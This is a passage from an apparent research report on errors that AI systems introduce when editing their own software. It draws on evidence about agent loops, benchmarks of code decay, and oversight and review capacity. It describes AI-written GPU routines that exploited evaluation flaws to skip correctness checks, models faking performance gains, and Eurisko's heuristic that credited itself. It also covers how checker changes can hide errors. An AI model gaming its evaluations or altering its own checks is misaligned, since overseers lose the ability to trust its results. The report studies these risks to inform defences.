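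It is clear here that the AI wrote the code and that the software's behaviour changed. But Schneier does not say what the software was for, so his post does not show that the AI was editing its own software.

Merging changes can also undo earlier work. When two people or AI systems separately change the same lines of a program, the version-control system cannot combine their edits automatically, so someone has to resolve the conflict. A careless resolution keeps one edit and discards the other. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) reports that language models sometimes did this, silently undoing earlier work that a person later noticed and restored.

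In Roy's Kitchen Loop, AI agents develop a program with almost no human involvement. They try out the product as a user would, write up what fails, repair it, review one another's changes, merge them and run regression tests. Over about seven weeks and more than 285 rounds, the agents merged over 1,094 changes into two pieces of financial software. Roy reports no regressions, but he counts only those that the loop's own tests detected in merged code. People stepped in most often because of bad conflict resolution, so the agents did introduce regressions, and at least some got past the automatic checks.

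### Faults in the loop's own tooling

The agents also maintain the scripts that schedule their work and merge their changes. These scripts are part of the harness, so they count as the AI's own software in this report.

One of the merge scripts calculated how much memory was free by multiplying the number of free pages, the blocks in which an operating system counts memory, by the size of a page. It used 4,096 bytes, the usual size on many computers, but a page on Apple's own chips has 16,384 bytes. With 500,000 free pages, the machine had about 8.2 gigabytes available, but the script would have reported about 2. The machine therefore seemed short of memory, and no merges went through for five rounds in a row, which would take between seven and nineteen hours at the loop's usual pace.

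The loop's periodic review of its own behaviour detected the pattern, an agent corrected the number, and the regression tests confirmed the repair. Roy does not say who wrote the faulty line, or whether the script had ever worked on an Apple machine. Either a person or an AI could have copied the number from code for another computer, so it is unclear whether the AI introduced this error into its own software or inherited it.

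A stronger candidate is an optimisation of the review process, in which an AI auditor examines each proposed change before it is merged. To avoid auditing a rejected change again when nobody has altered it, the merge script keeps a record of rejections. Roy says that the loop devised and implemented this itself. Elsewhere in the paper, he lists an undefined variable in the merge script that left the record "completely non-functional". This suggests that the AI wrote an optimisation that did not work, although Roy doesn't connect the two passages and a later edit could have removed the variable's definition.

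Something similar may have happened with changes that repeatedly failed to merge. The script used to keep retrying them, so the loop's maintainers, mostly its own agents, made it give up after two failures and attach a "needs attention" label. In rounds 71 to 73, permanent labels of this kind blocked all merging for 62 hours. The loop's review found the cause, and later rounds made the labels expire. Again, Roy does not say that the labels came from the earlier repair, but the account makes it likely. If they did, a one-time decision stayed in force when it should have lapsed, which is almost the reverse of the caching bug.

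Some failed repairs leave the original error in place without introducing a new one. One component of the financial software hung while opening a network connection, and an agent tried to fix this with a five-second time limit. The agent put the limit around a later step, so the component still hung. The next round's test showed this, and a second repair worked.

### Speed-ups that skip the work

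A program's speed is easier to measure than its correctness. A search that generates thousands of programs and keeps the fastest will therefore favour any program that saves time by doing something wrong, as long as it passes the correctness check.

This happened to Sakana AI, a Japanese company, with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write routines for Nvidia's chips. In 2025 the company claimed that these routines ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the roughly 30,000 routines in the published collection.

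Sakana then corrected the claim. In a statement that Hackster reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it skip the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and began revising its paper.

That September, some of the company's researchers examined the problem in more detail in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper looked at KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that researchers commonly use to test AI-written routines. METR had already found about 40 of the tasks faulty. In some, the correct results are so small that rounding errors can exceed them. If every correct result is about 0.000001 and the check accepts anything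 within 0.00001 of it, a routine that returns zeros without calculating anything will pass and will be extremely fast. In others, the results hardly change when the random inputs change, so a routine can pass by returning stored values. KernelBench also tests each task on inputs of only one size, so a routine can pass even if it fails on every other size.

Lange and colleagues found routines with apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times that depended on such gaps. They also ran a newer version of their own system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 after they excluded the faulty tasks. Leaving out a calculation that never affects a task's result is a correct optimisation of that task, but it doesn't show that the AI can make the calculation itself faster.

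A later paper, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, compares its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest routine in Sakana's collection that passes a separate review for cheating.

An AI wrote Sakana's routines, and the faulty ones did not do what the PyTorch versions did. But they were entries in a benchmark, and Sakana's account does not suggest that the models ran on them. Some of the faults may also have arisen because the AI was optimising for the wrong goal rather than because it made a mistake.

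The pattern extends beyond one company. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models removed features to fake performance gains on realistic optimisation tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats fake gains on an easily computed measure as a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

One experiment certainly involved an AI changing its own software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit the program that gave it its tools and working methods. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The modified agent then attempted a set of programming tasks. The best version solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the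 original.

In rounds 4 and 56, on the way to the best version, the edits produced an agent that scored lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues discarded any version that failed to compile, and any that could no longer edit code, because an agent that breaks its own editing tool can't repair itself. In a comparison where each agent had to build on the latest working version instead of choosing from the whole collection, a single poor edit made later progress harder.

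A discarded agent that had lost its ability to edit would be a clear example of a self-introduced error. The main account of the experiment implies that there were such agents, because it separates agents that could still edit from those that couldn't, but it doesn't describe what went wrong in any of them. The two lower scores are weaker evidence. The researchers first tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks, and the underlying model's output varies from run to run. Chance gives such a score a standard error of up to about six percentage points, so a small drop need not mean that the new code was worse. Even a real drop may come from an unhelpful feature, which is a bad design choice but not necessarily an error.

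### How many are confirmed

A case counts as a confirmed self-introduced error only if its source establishes all three parts of the definition.

| Case | AI made the edit | AI's own software | New error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cleared on every turn | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Workaround removed, compiler fault exposed | Not stated | Yes | No, the compiler fault was older |
| `break` changed to `continue` | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
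| Earlier work lost in merges | Yes | Not stated | Yes, but only in general terms |
| Wrong memory page size | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Record of rejections that did not work | Yes, for the original optimisation | Yes | Probably |
| Labels that never expired | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Sakana's processor routines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents that rewrote their own code | Yes | Yes | No, only lower scores and a rule for discarding versions |

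None of the nine cases meets all three conditions for a self-introduced error. The record of rejections comes closest, and it would qualify if the optimisation introduced the undefined variable. The low count is weak evidence of how common such errors are, because companies that explain their failures in public rarely say who or what wrote the faulty line. If the software does not have to be the AI's own, three cases are confirmed: the changed keyword, the lost merges and the Sakana routines.

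## Whether self-introduced errors are a separate risk

None of the nine cases above is a fully confirmed self-introduced error, so nobody can yet show from experience that such errors are a separate risk. The argument for treating them as one rests on four claims about how people check software. First, test results and proofs apply only to the version that was checked, so they do not cover the code after an edit. Second, AI systems make different mistakes from people, and reviewers trained on human mistakes overlook them. Third, changes arrive faster than people can review them. Fourth, some changes affect the code that decides which changes to accept. If all four claims hold, an error that an AI adds to its own software is more likely to get in, and to stay in, than one that a programmer makes.

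### Old evidence about new code

A proof of correctness applies only to particular source code, as Yampolskiy noted, so software that keeps rewriting itself needs a new proof each time. A record of ordinary use is also evidence, but it too applies only to the version that was run. If a program has run *n* times without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/*n*. If the original scoring program has run 300,000 times without a wrong result, that limit is about 1 in 100,000. The version that ends the loop at 100 has no such record, although nearly all its lines are the same.

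If an inherited error often caused trouble, someone would probably have found it by now. A self-introduced error is new, so it may well fail on every tenth input.

Re-checking may take little work, however. Yampolskiy himself suspected that proving a slightly modified program correct is easier than starting from nothing, and for the scoring program he was right. The original proof showed that after *k* scores `top` equals max(0, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ). The faster version may stop before the end of the list, so its proof needs one more step, to show that no later score is higher than `top`. That step takes a minute to write, and it works only if no score exceeds 100, which is the hidden assumption.

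Rerunning the old tests takes even less work but is much less informative. If every score in the tests is below 100, a faster version that goes wrong only at 100 or above will still pass. Anthropic put its caching change through several kinds of tests and reviews, and none of them caught the fault. People write tests for the ways the existing version might fail, but an optimisation often adds a new one, such as mishandling a second request after a long pause. Even a small edit can need a lot of checking. For example, Anthropic exposed a compiler fault by removing one workaround.

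This claim is true of present systems, but it is just as true of edits by people. It is a reason to trust any changed code less than unchanged code, rather than to trust an AI's changes less than a colleague's.

### Whether AI systems make different mistakes

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and gave each function's description to three language models, which wrote their own versions. They then checked all the functions with static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs.

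The kinds of problem differed too, as these rounded counts of findings show. (The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and the small open model gpt-oss-20B for C.)

| Finding | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: unused argument | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| Python: command injection | 2,200 | 13,400 | 10,900 | 7,300 |
| Python: poor check for unusual conditions | 13,200 | 1,500 | 500 | 8,200 |
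| C: buffer overflow | 29,200 | 22,500 | 16,800 | 14,200 |
| C: race condition | 3,100 | 5,200 | 6,600 | 3,700 |

The models left more command injection flaws and race conditions than people did. Command injection lets an attacker hide an instruction to the operating system in a program's input. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. People left more buffer overflows, in which a C program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and their C code had more high-severity security findings than any model's.

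These counts include many findings about untidy code that works, such as an argument that a function never uses. No analyser can establish that a function does what its description requires, so these tools would mostly miss an optimiser's typical error, a fast program with a wrong result. The models also wrote new functions from descriptions, whereas an AI optimising its own software edits existing code.

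The three models are also old, so Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, on 600 tasks from a set on which the older models had done badly. Its code had about as many defects as the human originals (933 against 947), in a similar mix. But the analyser flagged security problems in 30.2% of Claude's functions, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. This gap was clearly larger than chance would explain only in Python. So the difference between the kinds of defects in AI and human code seems to be shrinking as models improve, and what remains is mostly about security.

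Studies of real projects disagree about whether AI systems make more mistakes than people. They follow pull requests, which are packaged changes that an author asks a project to merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared 2,012 merged pull requests by coding agents with 4,063 by people, nearly all from the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a fix, against 2.34% of the people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A language model made most of the decisions about whether a later change repaired the earlier one, and a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with 90% of the fixes it identified.

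Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects undid 11.5% of people's changes from the same period within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's agent Devin. Three other agents did not differ detectably from people. Which agent wrote a change therefore mattered more than whether an agent wrote it.

Two further studies found no excess of errors from AI agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs, and found that agents introduced bugs at about the same rate as humans or slightly less often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, took more than 60 million bug fixes and checked whether an AI had made the previous change to the same file. This happened less often than AI's share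 of all changes would predict.

No study assigned tasks at random, which probably explains some of the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that developers mostly give agents documentation, dependency updates and tests, where mistakes do less damage, so the agents' good results may be partly due to easy tasks. Nobody in these studies asked an agent to speed up its own serving code.

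The evidence is thinnest for the part of the claim that reviewers overlook an AI's mistakes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 participants reviewed code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some of the code was labelled as written by a language model. Judging by the title, the label made people slower but no more thorough. This is consistent with reviewers applying their old habits to AI-written code, but the experiment varied the label and not the type of mistake, so it can't show that those habits miss an AI's mistakes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers caught a larger share of the mistakes, or that the code contained more of them.

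It is reasonable, then, to say that current AI systems make somewhat different kinds of mistakes, but not that they make more of them. It is plausible that reviewers miss these mistakes more often, but none of these studies measures this.

### More changes than people can read

The shortage of review time is much better documented. Each engineer at Anthropic merges about eight times as much code as in 2024, so even if their colleagues spent twice as long on review, each line would get only a quarter of the time it did then.

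*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and 3.4 times as many agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. Developers also reported that some people now submit changes they do not understand, and so cannot answer a reviewer's questions. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined what tool vendors, project maintainers and others had written about AI agents and pull requests. The most common complaint was about review capacity, which came up in 35 documents from 24 sources. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring software teams, showing that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and that review took 91% longer. A vendor's figures need some caution, but these are consistent with the other findings.

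Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in open-source projects have no recorded human review.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects, which are closer to an AI's own software. The amount of code had grown, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, by far the fewest on changes from automated accounts. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean worse review, since the code may have needed less criticism. But the paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

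Automated review can grow along with the code, but it has to be good to keep the number of undetected errors from rising. If a team merges eight times as many changes with the same share of errors, and people catch the same proportion of errors as before, an added automatic reviewer must catch seven out of eight of the errors that people miss.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers reach that level only for some errors. Each of its experiments used five short Python functions with one planted bug each, so the samples are tiny. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the rule the bug broke. One function calculated an insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year, where the convention was to count the actual days. A reviewer who sees only the code can't know about that convention. The early exit in the scoring program is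 a similar error, because the two added lines don't show whether a score can exceed 100.

An automated reviewer can read all the code, but someone still has to write down what the software is supposed to do. If the reviewer is itself a language model, it may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code.

Of the four claims, this one has the strongest evidence for current systems. But it is about the volume of changes to review, and overloaded reviewers would check a change containing a human error just as hurriedly.

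### Changes to the checker

Some of an AI's own software controls changes to the rest. Evaluation code compares a new model with the old one, and a merge script accepts or rejects changes. Yampolskiy cites the computer scientist Hugo de Garis's concern that no higher module evaluates the top-level structures of a self-improving system, so it is hard to tell whether a change to them was good.

Let *C*(*P*) be the score that a checker *C* gives to a program *P*. The system replaces *P* with *P*′ if *C*(*P*′) ≥ *C*(*P*). An edit that makes the program worse but leaves *C* unchanged will usually lower the score, so the system will keep *P*. But if the edit also changes *C* to *C*′, the system compares *C*′(*P*′) with *C*′(*P*), and an error in *C*′ can reverse the result. The scoring program is such a checker. With the early exit, it ranks a model that scores 100 above a later one on the list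 that scores 104, so the team keeps the worse model.

AI safety researchers disagree about how much self-introduced errors matter. The optimists say that a typical bug in a learning system is something like a missing minus sign in a term that is usually small. The system learns more slowly until someone notices and corrects the sign. They cite a bug that gave OpenAI's game-playing bots a negative reward for reaching level 25, which made them play worse but did no other harm. They also see little danger in two errors that cancel each other out, because anyone who repaired only one would see the results collapse at once. And they expect that a sensible AI would test a modification on a copy of itself before adopting it.

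Pessimists reply that this argument assumes there is a working way to notice errors. They point to changes in how the system makes or evaluates its own modifications, and give Eurisko as an example.

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb, called heuristics, and could write new ones, including heuristics about writing heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. In the pessimists' version of the story, Eurisko gave itself a kind of cancer and stopped working, and its programmer had to notice and restart it.

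In his own 1983 account, Lenat describes a new heuristic that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. At first he could not see why, but then he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising discovery. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. The heuristics had access to all the code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they could not modify it. This was an early *protected verification layer*, a checker whose code, data and records cannot be altered by the changes it evaluates.

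This case partly supports both sides. Lenat noticed the error and it did little damage, as the optimists would expect. But he noticed it by reading a suspiciously successful heuristic himself, while the program's own measure rated it highly. Testing a modified copy would not have helped if the test had relied on the copy's own scores. In this report's terms, the heuristic was a self-introduced error, and the open credit system that made it possible was an inherited one. Eurisko was also small enough for one person to read, which is no longer true of an AI company's code.

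A mild form of the problem already exists. In Roy's Kitchen Loop, the agents maintain their own merge script, and an error in it kept labels from expiring. The error was noticeable because it stopped all merging. If the script had instead let through changes it should have blocked, the extra merges would have looked like high productivity.

### The case for ignoring origin

A software engineer could accept most of this and still see no new category of risk. An error an AI introduces while optimising is a regression, and programmers have dealt with regressions for decades. A wrong score does the same harm whoever wrote the code. If an error has probability *p*, does harm *h* per day and stays for *t* days, the expected loss is *p* × *h* × *t*, with no separate term for who introduced it. A team should start with the errors that could do the most damage.

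The documented cases suggest that an error's origin is a poor guide to its severity. The compiler fault behind Claude's wrong tokens was older than the edit that exposed it, and it affected paying customers for more than a week. The Kitchen Loop's labels, which an AI probably introduced, only delayed some merging.

Self-introduced errors are easier to undo than inherited ones, because a version without the error exists. A team can go back to it in minutes, as Anthropic did with its misconfigured TPU servers. For an inherited error, someone has to work out what correct code would look like. Agents also fix many of their own errors. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed an agent's faulty change came from the same agent.

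Authorship is not a term in the formula, but it can affect the terms. A shortage of reviewers raises *p*, and an error in the checker raises *t*, possibly by a lot. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. With AI in particular, going back to the old version is also of limited use once a flaw has reached a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing the flaw is expensive because the company has to train the model again, and that the company may never find the flaw in the first place.

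The engineer is right about the ranking of risks. A harmless slip by an AI deserves less attention than an old human error in code that trains the next model. Knowing an error's origin still helps in choosing a check, because comparing the code before and after the AI's changes exposes only the errors the AI introduced.

### Approval without understanding

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, declared that an AI system should copy or improve itself only if people explicitly agree and take part. Current practice formally complies, since even when Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition of "leads" does not require the person to understand what they approve, and they consider approval without understanding meaningless. Cao similarly worries that engineers could become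 "rubber stamps".

The distinction matters most for changes to the checker. Where people approve changes and look at the results, they have other ways to notice errors that a corrupted checker misses. Someone may compare the new model with an old one by hand, and customers complain, which is how Anthropic found its caching bug. The error still does harm, but for a limited time. A system that approved its own changes would have only its checker to rely on, and an error in the checker could prevent its own detection and that of every later error it let through. Self-introduced errors would then be a separate risk in the full sense, because no inherited error elsewhere in the program could disable its own detection in this way. The other three claims do not depend on such a system. They apply today, to the extent that the evidence supports them, and are a reason to check all new code more.

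No sharp line separates the two situations. An engineer who approves forty changes in an afternoon without reading them never uses their veto, and the software develops much as it would without them. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test for this with *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or the optimisation of a system, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Because the audits would only sample the work, they would not slow every change, but they would leave most changes unexamined. They would show whether a team understands its software in general, but could easily miss the one edit that contains the error.

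## How undetected errors build up over repeated changes

A single faulty edit that review misses often does little harm, but such errors can add up when an AI changes the same software thousands of times. Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that errors that don't reduce a self-improving system's performance are very hard to detect, so they may pass from one generation to the next and build on each other. Once enough errors build up, the system might malfunction, misjudge the quality of its next version or break down completely. He compared this to mutations accumulating in living things.

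### Errors as mutations

Many mutations make no difference to an organism's survival, so natural selection does not remove them. Dormant errors in software are similar. The scoring program's wrong starting value and its early exit at 100 do no harm until the environment changes, for example when the team switches to log-probabilities or introduces bonus points.

But mutations are random, whereas an AI reads the code before changing it and may repair old errors, sometimes without noticing. Suppose it speeds up the scoring program by replacing the whole loop with Python's built-in function `max`. The program now correctly returns −2 for `[−4, −2]` and 104 for `[100, 104]`. This removes both the inherited error and the one the AI introduced earlier, although nobody had reported either.

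Repairs of this kind limit the accumulation. Suppose each change adds *u* undetected errors on average, and each existing error has a probability *r* of disappearing with any later change. The expected number of errors *E* then follows

*E*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *r*)*E*ₙ + *u*.

Suppose each change has a probability *u* of adding an undetected error, and each existing error has a probability *r* of being removed at each change. If *r* is zero, the number of errors grows without limit. Otherwise it levels off at *u*/*r*. To take invented figures, if one change in 50 adds an error and each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removal per change, the number levels off at 20, and software that starts with no errors will contain about 13 after a thousand changes. The limit can be high because nobody has a reason to look for an error that causes no failures. Twenty errors also form 190 pairs, and any pair might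 cause a failure that neither error would cause alone.

Yampolskiy drew a second comparison with biology. Some stretches of DNA are nearly identical in related species, and he asked whether a self-improving system would likewise have to keep some parts unchanged, such as its goals and the module that verifies new versions. This DNA probably stays the same because organisms with changes there tend to die, but a system with a damaged verification module keeps running, and its scores may even go up.

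### Repair and damage rates

It is easier to measure rates for a small program that is simply either correct or faulty. Let *a* be the probability that one round of editing makes a faulty program correct (the repair rate), and *b* the probability that it makes a correct program faulty (the damage rate). If *x*ₙ is the share of programs that are correct after *n* rounds, then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *b*)*x*ₙ + *a*(1 − *x*ₙ).

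The share stops changing at *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), where repairs and damage balance. This value does not depend on the starting share. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *a* − *b*.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates. They picked 20 programming-contest problems at random and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some faulty. The median program was about 40 lines long. In each round, they gave a language model the current program and told it to fix any bugs. Its edited version became the input for the next round. The model did not see the contest problem, any tests or any earlier version. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its hidden tests, 23 on average.

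For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, *a* was 0.062 and *b* was 0.293 when it started from correct programs and replaced a few lines at a time. At these rates, the long-run share of correct programs is 0.062/0.355, or about 17%. If all the programs were correct at the start, 71% would still be correct after one round, 27% after five and 18% after ten.

The damage rate was high because the models kept reporting bugs in correct programs. In one run, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, giving a reason each time. Some of these cycles alternated endlessly between a correct program and a faulty one.

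The 17% is an extrapolation, and other results from the same study show how fragile it is. The last column of this table applies the formula to the rates Wang-Lin and colleagues measured for Gemini. For every measurement, they had set the model to give the same output for the same input.

| Starting programs | How the model edited | *a* | *b* | Long-run correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Replaced a few lines | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
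| Correct | Rewrote the whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Faulty | Replaced a few lines | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Faulty | Rewrote the whole file | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

When the AI rewrites whole files, changing the starting programs moves the figure in the last column from 20% to 58%. Constant rates would give the same figure for any starting programs, so the rates must depend on the program. The rates also change during a run. Once this version of Gemini returns a program unaltered, it will do so in every later round, so a program that is correct at that point stays correct. In the constant-rate model, a later round can always break a correct program.

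The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, is older and smaller still, and the same calculation gives it between 1% and 23%. Both models also saw only the code, with no specification. A coding agent at an AI company normally knows what the software is for and can run tests, so its damage rate should be much lower. These percentages are less reliable than the study's broader finding that blind repair can do more harm than good.

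Editing less often would not help by itself. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen that tracked whether the model judged code to be buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, which left all the correct programs intact but repaired none of the faulty ones. If a milder intervention halved both *a* and *b*, the share of correct programs would reach the same long-run level, but more slowly.

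Smaller edits might help more, if the model can still find the real fault. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 repaired 84.5% of faulty Python programs on its first attempt, but only 52.2% without changing more lines than necessary. Asking it for minimal changes raised the share repaired without excess changes to 62.6%, and slightly raised the overall repair rate. The test covered only single repairs, so it doesn't show how much damage unnecessary changes would do over many rounds.

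### When a test blocks damaging edits

Suppose a test suite runs after each edit and restores the previous version if a test fails. If it catches a share *c* of the damaging edits and never blocks a good repair, the damage rate falls to (1 − *c*)*b*, and the long-run correct share becomes *a*/(*a* + (1 − *c*)*b*). With Gemini's first pair of rates, the results are:

| Damaging edits caught | Long-run correct share |
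|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

Even a mediocre test is therefore worth having, but a high share of correct programs requires a very good one. Wrongly rejecting good changes also lowers that share. If a suite that catches 90% of the damage also blocks half of the repairs, the share falls from 68% to 51%. An acceptance rule has to balance the risk of accepting harmful changes against the risk of rejecting good ones.

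These figures are for one small program. If a system has 20 independent parts, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 36%.

The table also assumes that the errors that get past the tests are as easy to repair as the rest, but they are probably harder, because rerunning the same tests in later rounds won't reveal them. Suppose the suite catches 90% of the damage, but the errors it misses are ten times as hard to repair. Damage and repair then both happen at a tenth of their previous rates, so the share of correct programs falls ten times more slowly but still ends at 17%, as it would without the tests. This example puts Yampolskiy's argument in numerical form, and it suggests that adding new kinds of test matters more in the long run than running the existing ones more often.

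### Longer runs with stronger models

The models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' study kept repairing a finished program, but AI developers more often ask for new features, which an agent has to build on its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text, and later extends it to support more programming languages, search for structural patterns and make automatic corrections. At each stage the agent gets the new requirements and its code from the previous stage, but it gets no record of its earlier reasoning and never sees the tests.

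The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, met all the new requirements in 55 of the 196 stages. The program also passed every test from earlier stages in only 29 of these. In the other 26, just under half, the new features worked but at least one earlier test failed. The proportion is higher if first stages are excluded, because they have no earlier tests to fail. These figures do not separate regressions from features that had never worked, but in both cases the agent added new features while an earlier requirement was unmet.

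Newer models have hardly changed this. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra meets the new requirements in 62 stages and all requirements in 32, and Claude Opus 5.5 does so in 58 and 28 respectively. About half of the apparent successes leave an earlier requirement unmet. The leaderboard runs used different settings from the original ones, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains agents' changes across 98 milestones, on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

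*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used reversible edits to separate accumulated damage from the difficulty of new work. A model might split an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense and then merge them back in date order, which would reproduce the original document if the model made no errors. Across 52 kinds of document, the three strongest of the 19 models lost or corrupted about 25% of the content over 20 edits. In runs of 100 edits with four OpenAI models, the losses slowed but did not stop. A model that sees only the current version cannot restore information that an earlier edit deleted, so the repair rate for such losses is close to zero.

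The results for code were much better. Python was the only one of the 52 kinds of document in which most models (17 of 19) kept at least 98% of the content. An AI's code may therefore not decay as its other documents do. But code that scores 98% can still contain a serious bug, because a single wrong keyword can crash a program.

The pattern of losses also fits poorly with the mutation analogy, since harmless mutations would accumulate more evenly. About 80% of the total loss came from rare edits that each lowered the score by at least ten percentage points, and between those edits the models often reproduced documents almost perfectly. Large losses should also be easier to catch than small ones if a check compares each version with the one before. The experiment had no such check, so the next edit started from the damaged version.

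Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%. A company that tests an AI on one change at a time could therefore misjudge the effect of a hundred changes.

### Whether errors lead to more errors

If the repair and damage rates are constant, the correct share approaches its long-run value smoothly and stays there, so there is no critical mass of errors. A sudden breakdown of the kind Yampolskiy described can happen only if existing errors make new ones more likely or repairs less likely.

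The experiments give mixed evidence of feedback. In Laban and colleagues' study, 13.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had a large loss within the first two edits. If that risk had stayed the same for each later pair of edits, 77% of runs would have had a large loss by the twentieth edit, but only 50% did. The risk fell over time, perhaps because some documents were easy for the model throughout.

Orlanski and colleagues found that their agents tended to add new logic to functions that were already complicated, which is a possible source of feedback. They measured this "erosion" as the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects, and averaged 0.68 in the agents' code against 0.34 in the human projects. In one problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew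 from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

A program can pass every test while its code erodes, so erosion, though not itself an error, is closer to Yampolskiy's neutral mutations than most actual bugs are. Erosion would also create feedback if tangled code led to more mistakes. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate the effect, since later stages had more requirements as well as more failures. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid common patterns of bloated code reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct stages also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions made the code cleaner at the start but did little to slow its later decline.

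Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, looked at whether damage makes repair harder. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 538 faulty Python programs, each with an instruction that confidently placed the fault in the wrong part of the code. When asked separately, the models mostly recognised the instructions as wrong, but they followed them anyway. The three open models ended up with fewer working programs when given a wrong diagnosis than when given none.

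The researchers then took the programs that failed more tests than before and continued for up to five rounds. In each round, another model wrote a new wrong instruction based on the current code. The model under test also saw a failing test, but it did not escape the bad advice any more often. Finally, each model had five rounds to repair the damage using its own judgement and the test results. Most of the programs never passed more tests than the original faulty version had. Models starting from the original faulty programs recovered far more often, mostly within two rounds.

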